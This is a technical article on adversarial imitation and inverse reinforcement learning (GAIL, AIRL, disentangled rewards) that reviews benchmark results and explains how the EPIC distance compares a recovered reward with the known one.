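GAIL and AIRL are similar as pure imitation algorithms. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) derives that, with the best possible discriminator, GAIL's reward is log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π) and AIRL's is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), up to constants. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while AIRL minimizes the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(ρ_π/ρ_E) over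 the pairs that the learner visits. The two rewards differ most on behavior that the expert avoids. As ρ_E goes to zero, GAIL's reward falls to 0, while AIRL's goes to minus infinity. Both objectives reach their minimum when the visit rates match, and neither includes the expert's reward, so whether AIRL counts as an IRL algorithm depends entirely on f.

### Why the advantage is not enough

The version of AIRL described so far does not restrict f, and it recovers the advantage. The advantage is the *entangled* reward that sends an agent to the wrong room in the two-door example after the doors swap places.

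The advantage also contains no information beyond the expert's action probabilities. Kang points out that econometricians had long been getting the same quantity by fitting a model to observed choices and taking logarithms. A behavior-cloning network that outputs action probabilities provides it too, without a discriminator or any interaction with the environment. So if adversarial training stopped here, it would be an expensive way to compute log π_E. (It may still give a better estimate from a small number of demonstrations, because the learner also has to visit the right states.)

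To recover the known reward, the algorithm has to split each advantage into an immediate reward and the value of what follows. Fu and colleagues build this split into the discriminator. Suppose that the known reward depends only on the current state and that each action has a single, certain outcome s′. The soft Q-value is then r(s) + γV(s′), and the advantage is

A(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

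Accordingly, they replace the unrestricted f with

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g and h are two separate functions that train together. The h terms have exactly the form of potential shaping. If g = r and h = V, then f is the advantage, as convergence requires. After training, the experimenter keeps g as the recovered reward and discards h. In the robot tasks, Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a small neural network for h.

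Adding h does not help unless g is also restricted. If g can depend on the action, then for any choice of h there is a g that makes the sum equal to the advantage:

g(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) − γh(s′) + h(s).

For example, g is the advantage if h = 0 and the known reward if h = V. All of these pairs fit the demonstrations equally well and lead to the same discriminator, so training doesn't favor any of them. But a state-only g has to give the same number for left and right, so h must account for the whole difference between them.

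### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues want g to recover a *disentangled* reward. A recovered reward r′ is disentangled with respect to the known reward r and a set of dynamics if r′ and r have the same entropy-regularized optimal policy under every dynamics in that set. The policies must match exactly, and Fu and colleagues leave a version that allows for slightly suboptimal policies to future work. The advantage function is disentangled with respect to the training dynamics alone, which isn't very useful. The interesting case is the set of all possible dynamics.

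Their Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which a reward is disentangled with respect to all dynamics:

- the known reward depends only on the state;
- the recovered reward depends only on the state;
- the recovered reward produces the optimal policy in the training environment;
- the training environment is *decomposable*.

An environment is decomposable if every pair of its states is linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is also linked to s₃.

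The proof is easiest to follow for AIRL with deterministic dynamics. If f has converged to the advantage, then for every possible step from s to s′,

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Let δ = g − r be the error in the reward and Δ = h − V the error in the value function. Subtracting the right side from the left gives

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0.

Now suppose that s can lead to either s₁ or s₂. The first two terms are the same in both cases, so Δ(s₁) must equal Δ(s₂). Linked states therefore have the same Δ. In a decomposable environment all states are linked, so Δ is a constant c, and the equation becomes δ = (1 − γ)c. The result is

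g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c and h(s) = V(s) + c.

For example, with γ = 0.9, h might be too high by 10 in every state and g too high by 1. In their exact recovery result for AIRL, Fu and colleagues prove separately that g equals the known reward plus a constant. The constant doesn't change which policy is best as long as all episodes have the same length.

Theorem 5.1 uses the same reasoning for any IRL algorithm that returns a state-only reward. Two rewards with the same optimal policy can differ only by shaping. The difference between two state-only rewards can't depend on the action, so the potential must be the same in all states the agent could reach next. Because of the links between states, the potential is then the same throughout the environment.

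### What goes wrong without decomposability

Fu and colleagues use a three-state environment that is not decomposable in one of their proofs. An agent in a corridor S can go to room A or room B, and from either room it can only return to S. Suppose the known reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S, with γ = 0.9. The rooms are linked because S leads to both, but S is not linked to either room because no state leads to both S and a room.

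We can therefore add 10 to the reward of both rooms and subtract 9 from the corridor without changing the expert's behavior. Every visit to the corridor is followed by a visit to a room, so the changes cancel after discounting (−9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0). The new reward is 11 in A, 9 in B and −9 in S. It depends only on the state and explains the demonstrations perfectly.

If the door to A is now locked and the agent can wait in the corridor, the best plan under the known reward is to wait forever, for a return of 0. Under the recovered reward, waiting earns −9 per step, so the agent keeps walking in and out of B, for a true return of about −4.7. This couldn't have happened if the expert had been able to wait in the corridor during training. S would then have led to S, A and B, all three states would have been linked, and the altered reward would have predicted that the expert avoids waiting more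 than it really does.

Fu and colleagues also mention adding the option to stay put as a remedy. They state that decomposability holds if the agent can stay put in every state of an ergodic environment (one where the agent can always get from any state to any other), and that it holds in all of their experiments. Kang adds that environments with little branching often fail the condition. A state that the agent can start in but never reach afterward is also a problem, because h is unconstrained there. Whether the condition is sufficient is disputed, and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces it with a condition on the rank of the transition matrix.

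### Does a transferable reward have to be state-only?

Theorem 5.2, meant as the converse of Theorem 5.1, states that a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be a function of the state alone. The proof uses the corridor and the two rooms. Instead of rewarding the agent in the rooms, one can give it a reward of 1 for the action that leads to A, −1 for the action that leads to B, and 0 for coming back. As in the two-door example, this produces the same behavior only until someone swaps the two actions' destinations.

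The counterexample works for rewards that depend on the action, but the theorem as stated also excludes rewards that depend on the next state, which is too strong. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches, leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics. A state-only reward shaped this way depends on s′ but is still disentangled.

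The practical advice still holds despite this objection, because a network that takes s′ as an input must still extrapolate to transitions that never occurred in training, whereas a state-only network only needs to have been trained on the states. But in most of the standard robot tasks, the control cost makes the theorem's first assumption false, so even a perfect run of AIRL would recover only an approximation of the reward.

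### When actions have uncertain outcomes

The exact recovery result assumes deterministic dynamics because f depends on the next state that actually occurs, while the advantage averages over all possible next states. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state of value 10 or a state of value 0, the immediate reward is 0 and γ = 0.9. The advantage is 4.5 − V(s). With g and h at their correct values, f is 9 − V(s) after the good outcome and −V(s) after the bad one, so it equals the advantage only on average.

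Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as an estimate of the advantage from a single sample. But Kang shows that the discriminator may be unable to reach 0.5 everywhere, because no choice of g and h makes f equal to log π_E on every transition. Even if f is right on average, the proof only shows that the *expected* value of Δ is the same after every action, and in some environments this can be true without Δ being constant. For example, if one action always leads to the same state and the other leads with equal probability to a state where Δ is 1 higher or one where it is 1 lower, the expected value of Δ is the same for both actions even though Δ differs between the states. Kang mentions a later variant of AIRL that replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. This fixes the mismatch in the discriminator, but not the gap in the proof.

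The trajectory model behind AIRL's formula can also mispredict behavior when outcomes are random. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with an agent that can take a long, safe path or a shortcut that sometimes ends badly. Suppose the safe path has a total reward of 2, and the shortcut gives 4 or −10 with equal probability, for an average of −3. A maximum-entropy agent weights the two paths by exp(2) and exp(−3), so it takes the shortcut less than 1 percent of the time. The trajectory model instead weights each outcome by its probability times exp(reward), in effect treating good luck as something the agent can choose. The lucky shortcut gets 0.5 × exp(4) ≈ 27, the safe path gets exp(2) ≈ 7 and the unlucky shortcut gets almost nothing, so the model predicts that the expert takes the shortcut about 79 percent of the time.

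AIRL's learner doesn't take these risks, because its updates maximize an expected sum. But the argument connecting the discriminator to maximum-entropy IRL relies on the learner being able to reproduce the trajectory model's distribution, and no policy can do that if the model overstates the probability of favorable transitions. With deterministic dynamics, the two descriptions of the expert are the same, so this problem doesn't arise.

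### A test with 16 states

Fu and colleagues checked the theory in environments small enough to store every value in a table. Each had 16 states, four actions and a randomly drawn transition matrix. The known reward was 1 for any action in state 0 and 0 otherwise, and every episode started in state 1. They used soft value iteration, which computes the entropy-regularized policy directly, so the results don't depend on how well a reinforcement learning algorithm trained. They ran AIRL twice, once with a state-only g and once with one that could also depend on the action.

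The state-only version recovered the known reward up to a constant. The state-action version recovered a shaped advantage, as the theory predicts. To compare the results, Fu and colleagues subtracted a constant from each reward so that all had the same mean, and displayed them as shaded plots. They don't report a numerical error, so "recovered" here means the plots look the same.

They then drew a new transition matrix and computed a policy for each recovered reward in the new environment. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy for the state-action reward was only marginally better than choosing actions at random. This is about what one would expect, because where an action led under the old matrix doesn't predict where it leads under the new one.

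The success of the state-only version is more surprising, because randomly drawn transition matrices generally make the outcome of an action uncertain, and the exact recovery result covers only deterministic dynamics. The gap in the proof is probably harmless for random matrices. The expected value of Δ must be the same after all four actions, which gives three equations per state, or 48 equations for 16 unknown values of Δ. Unless the matrix has special structure, only a constant Δ satisfies them all. The discriminator still can't match the advantage on every transition, but apparently that didn't distort g enough to matter.

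The test's design almost guarantees that the other assumptions hold. The known reward is state-only, random transitions tend to link all the states, and an expert with an entropy bonus keeps trying every action, so the demonstrations can cover the whole table. In a simulated robot, the demonstrations cover only a small part of a continuous space, and g has to extrapolate to the rest.

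## How closely the learned policies imitate the expert

The known reward has a different scale in each task, so many papers convert the result of an imitation test to a normalized score:

(score − random score) / (expert score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. On simulated robots, GAIL and AIRL often reach 0.9 or more, as does behavior cloning, which doesn't learn a reward.

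### Scores on the standard robots

In their imitation tests, Fu and colleagues averaged scores over five runs and gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations. GAN-GCL is their implementation of the 2016 proposal to classify complete trajectories. The main version of AIRL had an unrestricted reward that could depend on the action, because this experiment did not test transfer.

| | Random | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL | AIRL, state-only | Expert |
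|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

The normalized scores run from 0.89 to 0.99 for GAIL and from 0.82 to 1.01 for AIRL, a difference that Fu and colleagues call negligible. These results count against the view, previously held by many researchers, that inferring a reward is inefficient when an algorithm only has to imitate. GAN-GCL did reasonably well on Pendulum and badly on everything else.

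The state-only version of AIRL scored lower than the unrestricted version on all four tasks, with only 0.67 on Half-Cheetah. But in the test with 16 states, the state-only reward still worked under new dynamics, while the unrestricted one did barely better than chance. Choosing between the two versions by imitation score would therefore mean choosing the wrong one for transfer.

Gleave and colleagues ran their own implementations on five robots, with five random seeds per task. All episodes had a fixed length, so no algorithm could benefit from the way episodes end.

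| | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 | −272 | −60 | 1 | −22 |
| GAIL | 2126 | 3010 | 2671 | 294 | 2643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3444 | 2675 | 276 | 722 |
| Behavior cloning | 1953 | 3446 | 2243 | 283 | 2512 |
| DAgger | 2321 | 4172 | 442 | 289 | 2669 |
| Expert | 2408 | 3465 | 2631 | 298 | 2673 |

GAIL came close to the expert on every robot. AIRL came close on three, but it was hardly better than random on Ant and scored 0.28 on Walker. Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL may simply not perform well on these two, since Fu and colleagues never tested it on Walker and used a custom version of Ant.

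Later results from the same library make this explanation doubtful for Ant. In imitation's *Benchmark Summary*, which covers ten runs per task on newer versions of the environments, AIRL scores 0.98 on Ant. It still scores only 0.46 on Walker, and its Half-Cheetah score falls from 0.99 to 0.63. DAgger, which failed on Hopper in the earlier results with 0.19, now scores 1.01. The robots are much the same, so the settings and the details of the environment probably matter about as much as the choice of algorithm.

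AIRL also varies a lot from run to run. Its standard deviation on Half-Cheetah is 0.41, against 0.02 for GAIL. AIRL averages 0.79 over all tasks, but 0.92 if we drop the best and worst quarters of the runs, so a minority of bad runs accounts for most of the shortfall.

Behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict the expert's next action, scored between 0.84 and 0.99 in 2022 and averages 0.93 on the later page, about the same as GAIL's 0.94 and well above AIRL. Predicting the expert's actions is therefore nearly enough to solve these tasks, so a high score for AIRL is very little evidence that it has found the reward.

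### Video games

Images make imitation much harder. After the usual preprocessing, an Atari observation contains 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for Humanoid, the most complex of the standard robots. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) trained AIRL on eight recordings of a PPO expert in two games, Catcher and the Atari racing game Enduro. Catcher is a simple game in which the agent moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, gaining a point for each catch and losing one for each miss.

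AIRL with a standard image network scored some points in Catcher but none in Enduro, where a random policy also scores none. Tucker and colleagues showed that the discriminator was memorizing the demonstrations. When they gave it new recordings of the same expert, it should have rejected about half but rejected more.

The most effective remedy was to train the discriminator on several batches of the learner's behavior instead of only the latest 1,024 steps. The experiments also rescaled the rewards after every discriminator update and tested compressing the images before passing them to the reward network. The best versions came close to the expert in Catcher, though all varied a lot between runs. In Enduro they scored some points, while the expert scored more than 400.

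The Enduro agent had learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but it kept hitting other cars. The score doesn't show whether the recovered reward failed to discourage collisions, or discouraged them but the policy hadn't yet learned to steer around the cars. Low imitation scores are often ambiguous in this way because the reward and the policy train together, and a problem with either can lower the score.

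### Demonstrations from people

The largest study of these methods is *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021), which trained more than 500,000 agents while randomly varying over 50 design choices. It used ten tasks with 11 demonstrations each, again keeping only every 20th step. Five tasks were the usual simulated robots with SAC experts. In the other five, a robot hand had to turn a pen, open a door or hammer a nail. The door and hammer tasks each came in two versions, one with demonstrations from a trained agent and one from a person.

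Rescaling the observations often changed the score more than switching the reward formula or reinforcement learning algorithm did, and whether it helped or hurt depended on the task.

AIRL's shaping term h, which is supposed to separate the reward from the advantage, hardly affected the imitation score. Including log π in the discriminator, as AIRL does, made the score worse, mainly because it worked badly with SAC, which learns from old experience as well as new. Orsini and colleagues point out that AIRL has these parts to recover transferable rewards, not to improve imitation. That is a fair defense of AIRL, but it also means that an imitation test can't show whether the parts work.

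Human demonstrations changed which choices worked best:

- With trained experts, the best reward formula was AIRL's log D − log(1 − D). With human demonstrations it was −log(1 − D), the formula that goes with GAIL.
- Showing the discriminator the expert's actions as well as the states usually helped with trained experts but hurt with people.
- Human demonstrations benefited more from regularization, which keeps the discriminator from memorizing quirks of the recordings.

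Orsini and colleagues suggest several reasons. Human demonstrators may pause to think before moving, so the most common action in a given state is to do nothing and the useful action is rare. Demonstrators could also stop recording whenever they felt they were done, while the learner always had to act for exactly 200 steps, so it may have been impossible to match their behavior exactly. That would hurt AIRL more than GAIL, because only AIRL's penalty for behavior that the expert avoids has no limit.

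Even the known reward did not quite match these demonstrators' behavior. In the door task, the reward is highest when the door is fully open, but a person might stop slightly before that.

The paper concludes that artificial demonstrations "are not a good proxy for human data", and that algorithms tuned only on trained experts may do poorly with human demonstrations. The evidence comes from two tasks with one robot hand, and the paper acknowledges that it is hard to generalize from them. The difference in episode length also comes from how the data were collected rather than from human behavior. Still, the two tasks show that the ranking of methods can flip between artificial and human demonstrations, so it is risky to choose a method based on the standard benchmarks.

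Orsini and colleagues also chose the best configurations by their scores under the known reward. In practice, someone who has human demonstrations but no reward function can't tune an algorithm that way, and would probably get worse results.

### What newer algorithms have changed

GAIL and AIRL train the policy on a reward that changes in response to it, which makes training unstable. Several recent methods avoid this adversarial training. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) limit how far the reward can move in each update. They prove that the expert's behavior never becomes less likely from one update to the next, provided the policy is optimal for the current reward at every step and the limit is tight enough. Their practical algorithm, PIRO, approximates this procedure with SAC and a looser limit.

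They tested it with a single demonstration per task, except for the pen task, which had ten human demonstrations. The scores are averages over five runs:

| | Behavior cloning | GAIL | AIRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1632 | 997 | 991 | 5967 | 5926 |
| Humanoid | 418 | 508 | 281 | 5955 | 5501 |
| Half-Cheetah | 221 | 1299 | 2251 | 12587 | 12266 |
| Pen, human demonstrations | 44 | −9 | −594 | 254 | 1063 |

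Behavior cloning no longer works with so little data, so these tasks separate the algorithms far better than the older benchmarks do. GAIL and AIRL score 997 and 991 on Ant, but an Ant that stands still for 1,000 steps collects a survival bonus of about 1,000, so their robots may never have learned to walk. PIRO matches the expert on all three robots but takes 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 5 to 8 for AIRL. It still has trouble learning from human demonstrations, and gets only about a quarter of the expert's score on the pen task.

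Chen and colleagues use this table to discuss both reward recovery and imitation. The numbers are the known reward that the policies collected, so on their own they support only the claim about imitation.

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report an aggregate imitation score 2.4 times that of earlier methods. Their algorithm, TRIRL, deals with a weakness of discriminator rewards, which only tell the policy how to correct its latest behavior. Each round has three steps:

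1. Take a large step in the direction that makes the reward fit the expert better.
2. Improve the policy on this new reward, but keep it close to the previous policy.
3. Go back and shorten the reward step to the point where the policy from step 2 is already optimal.

The third step works because a policy that has moved only part of the way toward the new optimum is fully optimal for a reward that has also moved only part of the way. If every calculation is exact, the final policy is therefore optimal for the recovered reward, and a good imitation score is evidence about that reward, at least in the training environment. This isn't true of GAIL, whose final policy comes from training on a long series of different rewards. In practice, TRIRL has to estimate the size of each correction from samples, so its final policy is only approximately optimal for the recovered reward.

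Some improvements in imitation don't depend on a better reward. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) adds supervised guidance from the expert to AIRL. Its policy approaches the expert's behavior faster than AIRL's and varies less during training, including in poker. But this supervision can improve the policy directly, even if the learned reward gets no better.

### Why a perfect score does not certify a reward

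Two policies can earn the same return in different ways, so an expert-level return doesn't guarantee expert-like behavior. Some papers therefore compare behavior directly. *Hybrid-AIRL* measures how well the policy's actions agree with the expert's, state by state, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the distance between the policy's and the expert's probability distributions over whole trajectories. These measure imitation better than return does, but a policy could match the expert perfectly on them even if the recovered reward were wrong.

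Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three options with known rewards of 20 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C. An IRL algorithm gets A right but swaps the other two, giving 0 to B and 10 to C. An expert that always takes the best option chooses A under either reward, so no number of demonstrations could reveal the mistake.

An entropy-regularized expert chooses B about once in 22,000 decisions. In principle these choices reveal the true order, but they are so rare that a record of 1,000 decisions has a 96 percent chance of containing only A. The imitation score doesn't reveal the order either, because the expert and an agent trained on the swapped reward both collect an average known reward of 19.999.

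If A becomes unavailable, the expert would switch to B and get 10. The agent with the swapped reward would switch to C and get 0, even though its reward and training have not changed.

A better expert makes fewer of the mistakes that would reveal how it ranks the options it rejects. As with the closed room in the two-door example, potential shaping doesn't cause the failure, so a state-only reward doesn't prevent it.

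Tucker and colleagues note the same limit in an early IRL method from 2004. With unlimited data, the method was guaranteed to match the expert's return in the original environment, but its policy could do arbitrarily badly under different dynamics. Fu and colleagues compare the usual imitation benchmarks to "testing on the training set". On their project page, Fu, Luo and Levine give the example of a robot that learns its reward in a laboratory and then must work in a home, where its usual best option may no longer exist.

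## Comparing the recovered reward with the known one

An experimenter who has both reward functions can compare them without training an agent, so a failed training run can't distort the result. But the experimenter has to decide how to measure the distance between two rewards, and the obvious measure ranks rewards badly.

### Why raw differences mislead

The obvious method is to evaluate both rewards on the same transitions and average the differences. Take the two-door example again, with γ = 0.9 and a known reward of 1 per step in room G and 0 elsewhere. Suppose an IRL algorithm could return any of these three rewards:

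- *Shaped*: the known reward plus potential shaping, with the value function as the potential. In the original layout it pays −9 for the step from X to B and 0 for every other step.
- *Action-based*: −9 for the action "left" in X, wherever it leads, and 0 for everything else.
- *Wrong room*: 0.5 per step in G, 0.6 per step in B and 0 in X.

The distances below give equal weight to the six combinations of state and action in the original layout.

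| | Average difference from the known reward | EPIC distance | New agent, original doors | New agent, swapped doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped | 1.83 | 0 | goes to G | goes to G |
| Action-based | 1.83 | 0.46 | goes to G | goes to B |
| Wrong room | 0.37 | 1 | goes to B | goes to B |

The wrong-room reward has the smallest average difference from the known reward of the three, but it is the only one that fails in both layouts. The average also can't distinguish the other two, which match on every transition in the original layout. Correlation alone is also unreliable, since the shaped reward is as good as the known reward under any dynamics but has a correlation of only 0.32 with it.

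### The EPIC distance

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions. It ignores the differences that never change the optimal policy, which are potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

**Remove the shaping.** Replace each reward R with a standard version of itself, the *canonically shaped* reward:

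C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ].

S and S′ are states drawn independently from a fixed distribution over states, and A is an action drawn from a fixed distribution over actions. The dynamics don't appear in the formula.

To see why this works, suppose R contains shaping with a potential Φ. Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Changes to Φ(s′) cancel against the term γR(s′, A, S′) in the same way. The last term is the same for every transition and removes any constant.

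Here is the calculation for the step from X to G, with all states and actions equally likely:

- known reward: 0 + 0.9 − 0 − 0.3 = 0.6;
- shaped reward: 0 − 2.97 + 3.30 + 0.27 = 0.6.

For a state-only reward r, the formula simplifies to γ(r(s′) − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward over all states. The canonical version therefore rewards the agent for the state it enters rather than the state it leaves.

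The experimenter calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards on transitions drawn from the *coverage distribution*, which specifies the transitions on which to compare the rewards and their frequencies. The correlation is 1 if one reward is an increasing linear function of the other, −1 if it is a decreasing one, and 0 if the rewards have no linear relationship. Multiplying either reward by a positive number does not change ρ.

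**Convert the correlation to a distance.** The EPIC distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance D = √((1 − ρ)/2) is 0 for ρ = 1, about 0.71 for ρ = 0 and 1 for ρ = −1. The correlation can be recovered from it as ρ = 1 − 2D². The square root ensures that the distance between two rewards is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Gleave and colleagues suggest using this property in benchmarks whose known reward takes a lot of resources to evaluate. If a substitute that takes fewer resources lies within 0.05 of the known reward, measuring against the substitute changes any distance by at most 0.05.

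The action-based reward has a distance of 0.46, even though it matches the shaped reward on every transition in the original layout, because the averages in the first step include impossible transitions, such as going right from X and arriving in B. Unlike the shaped reward, the action-based reward doesn't change with the destination, so the averages can't remove its shaping. If the coverage distribution includes both layouts equally, the action-based reward's distance rises to 0.71.

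Gleave and colleagues include impossible transitions on purpose, because they may become possible in another environment. This makes EPIC stricter than a retraining test. In their example on a 3 × 3 grid, two rewards called Path and Cliff have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds. Their EPIC distance is still 0.27, because the optimal policies differ if the agent sometimes slips. The best policy for Cliff then takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid the risk of falling, which has a penalty of 4.

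EPIC ignores the scale of a reward, so two rewards that differ only by a factor of ten have a distance of 0. However, an agent with an entropy bonus acts more randomly on the smaller one.

In environments with continuous states, the experimenter estimates all these averages from samples. Gleave and colleagues took 17 seconds to do 25 comparisons in a simple one-dimensional task, using 4,096 samples for each average. Training agents on the same rewards took over four hours.

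### What a small distance guarantees

An agent that optimizes the recovered reward may collect less of the known reward than it could have. This loss is called *regret*, and Gleave and colleagues prove that for optimal policies it is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ measures the size of the known reward. K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the behavior of the two optimal policies, one for each reward. If either policy makes some transition with probability p at some time step, then K times the coverage probability of that transition must be at least p. This has to hold for all transitions and time steps.

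The bound applies under any dynamics for which such a K exists. But if either optimal policy makes a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound doesn't apply. The experimenter usually can't check this in advance, because it requires knowing which transitions an agent trained on the recovered reward would make.

Even with full coverage, the bound is loose. The three rooms allow 18 combinations of state, action and next state, so uniform coverage gives K = 18. The bound is then the size of the reward times the distance, multiplied by 16 × 18 × 10 = 2,880, although an agent in this environment can lose at most 9. The theorem is more useful for showing that, with adequate coverage, the regret goes to zero as the distance does.

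A large distance between two reward functions doesn't guarantee high regret. If the environment moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies get the same expected return, so even a policy trained on the worst reward function has zero regret.

### Four learned rewards in PointMaze

Gleave and colleagues applied EPIC to PointMaze, where a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained experts with PPO on the known reward, using nine random seeds, and took demonstrations from the best expert. They then trained AIRL on 100,000 time steps of these demonstrations for a million steps, once with a state-only reward and once with a reward that could also depend on the action.

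Two other methods learned from the known reward more directly. Regression trained a network on labeled examples to predict the reward of each transition. Preference comparison learned from pairs of five-step clips, using the known reward to determine which clip was better.

The three coverage distributions were all recorded in the training maze, one from a policy that acts at random, one from an expert, and one from a mixture that switches between these two policies with a probability of 5 percent per step. Finally, new PPO agents were trained on each reward, with nine seeds, and scored by the known reward. Brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

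| | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | ρ, mixture | Generator policy | New agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – | −5.19 (−6.04 to −4.46) |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | >0.99 | – | −5.47 (−6.26 to −4.70) |
| Preference comparison | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | 0.99 | – | −5.57 (−5.90 to −5.26) |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | 0.67 | −5.43 | −27.3 (−27.3 to −27.3) |
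| AIRL, state-action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −0.60 | −5.05 | −30.7 (−31.7 to −29.9) |

Both versions of AIRL produced generator policies that imitated the expert well, scoring −5.43 and −5.05, about the same as agents trained on the known reward. But the state-only reward has a correlation of only 0.67 with the known reward, and the state-action reward correlates negatively with it. New agents trained on either recovered reward did very badly, which suggests that these rewards are meaningful only on the transitions that the generator policy makes.

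EPIC's strictness may partly explain the negative correlation, since a reward that depends on actions can have a large EPIC distance from the known reward and still work in the environment where it was learned. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the new agents failed in the original maze. AIRL's shaping term h doesn't explain the correlation either, because it doesn't affect EPIC distance.

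The confidence intervals for the distances are narrow, from 0.402 to 0.407 for the state-only reward and from 0.894 to 0.895 for the state-action reward. They cover only the sampling error in measuring one network's distance, not the variation between runs, which is probably much larger. Because AIRL's results vary so much, Gleave and colleagues ran each version five times and kept the run with the highest known reward. AIRL came last even though this selection should have helped it.

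The experiment shows that a generator policy can be good even when the recovered reward is far from the known one. It doesn't compare the methods on equal terms, and Gleave and colleagues didn't intend it to. Regression and preference comparison received new labels from the known reward throughout training, on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution, while AIRL received only expert demonstrations.

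The distance separates the two rewards that produce good returns in new agents, both below 0.06 under the mixture, from the two that don't. The same split appeared in an altered maze. But the reward at a distance of 0.404 did almost as badly as the one at 0.894, so the size of a large distance is a poor guide to how badly a reward will fail. Gleave and colleagues also measured the rewards at intermediate points in training, where distance and regret rose and fell together.

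### What narrow coverage hides

Gleave and colleagues also designed a reward, *Mirage*, to make their own method fail. It is identical to the known reward everywhere except near one spot, far from the agent's start and on the other side of the wall, where the reward is higher than at the real goal. New agents trained on it scored −30.4, as badly as those trained on AIRL's state-action reward.

Under expert coverage, Mirage's EPIC distance from the known reward is 0.00005, far less than that of any learned reward, because the expert goes straight to the goal and almost never goes near the false one. Random actions rarely lead there either, so the distance under random coverage is also small, at 0.017. Only the mixture of expert and random actions clearly shows that Mirage differs from the known reward, with a distance of 0.397, because the expert's actions take the agent around the wall and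 the random actions then make it stray from the route.

The regret bound's assumption fails here because the best policy for Mirage heads for the false goal, where expert coverage contains almost no transitions. Expert coverage is also the easiest to get, since anyone running an IRL benchmark already has the demonstrations.

The mixture works in PointMaze because random movement can take a point almost anywhere on a flat surface. A walking robot that acts at random mostly falls over, so the same mixture would cover much less of what a trained robot could do. Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including EPIC and training an agent on the reward, can only find errors on transitions that occur during the test.

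They also tried deliberately bad coverage distributions. In one, the agent moved at random inside a tiny square that didn't contain the goal. The regression reward, which trains nearly perfect agents, had a distance of 0.705 from the known reward, while Mirage had a distance of 0.00003. The known reward probably varies so little inside the square that the correlation mostly reflects small errors in the fit. In another, a policy walked to the corner opposite the goal, and the two AIRL rewards swapped places in the ranking. Drawing states and next states independently, which produces mostly impossible jumps, preserved the order of the four learned rewards but narrowed their distances to between 0.398 and 0.628.

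### High correlations in other papers

Some papers report much better agreement with the known reward. In Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, the recovered reward for Hopper has a correlation of 0.99 with the known one. Their algorithm trains a single network for the soft Q-value instead of a separate reward and policy. The Q-value determines both the policy and a reward:

r(s, a, s′) = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

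For Hopper, Garg and colleagues used a reward learned from ten demonstrations by experts trained with SAC. They summed the recovered and known rewards over whole episodes and correlated the totals. They don't specify which policy produced the episodes or describe any step that removes shaping.

A recovered reward can match the known reward's episode totals much more easily than its values at individual steps. Suppose three hoppers receive about 3 points per step and fall after 100, 500 and 1,000 steps, for totals of 300, 1,500 and 3,000. A recovered reward that gives 1 for every step, whatever the robot does, produces totals of 100, 500 and 1,000. The two sets of totals have a correlation of 1, although the recovered reward contains no information about running.

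Garg and colleagues' other results fit this concern. They report a correlation of 0.99 for CartPole, where the known reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls. Because that reward never varies, a correlation with individual rewards would be undefined, and the totals only measure how long the pole stayed up. The correlation is 0.86 on Half-Cheetah, whose episodes don't end early, and 0.67 on the video game Pong. On Hopper, the same measure gives 0.90 for GAIL, whose discriminator is supposed to end up giving every transition the same score.

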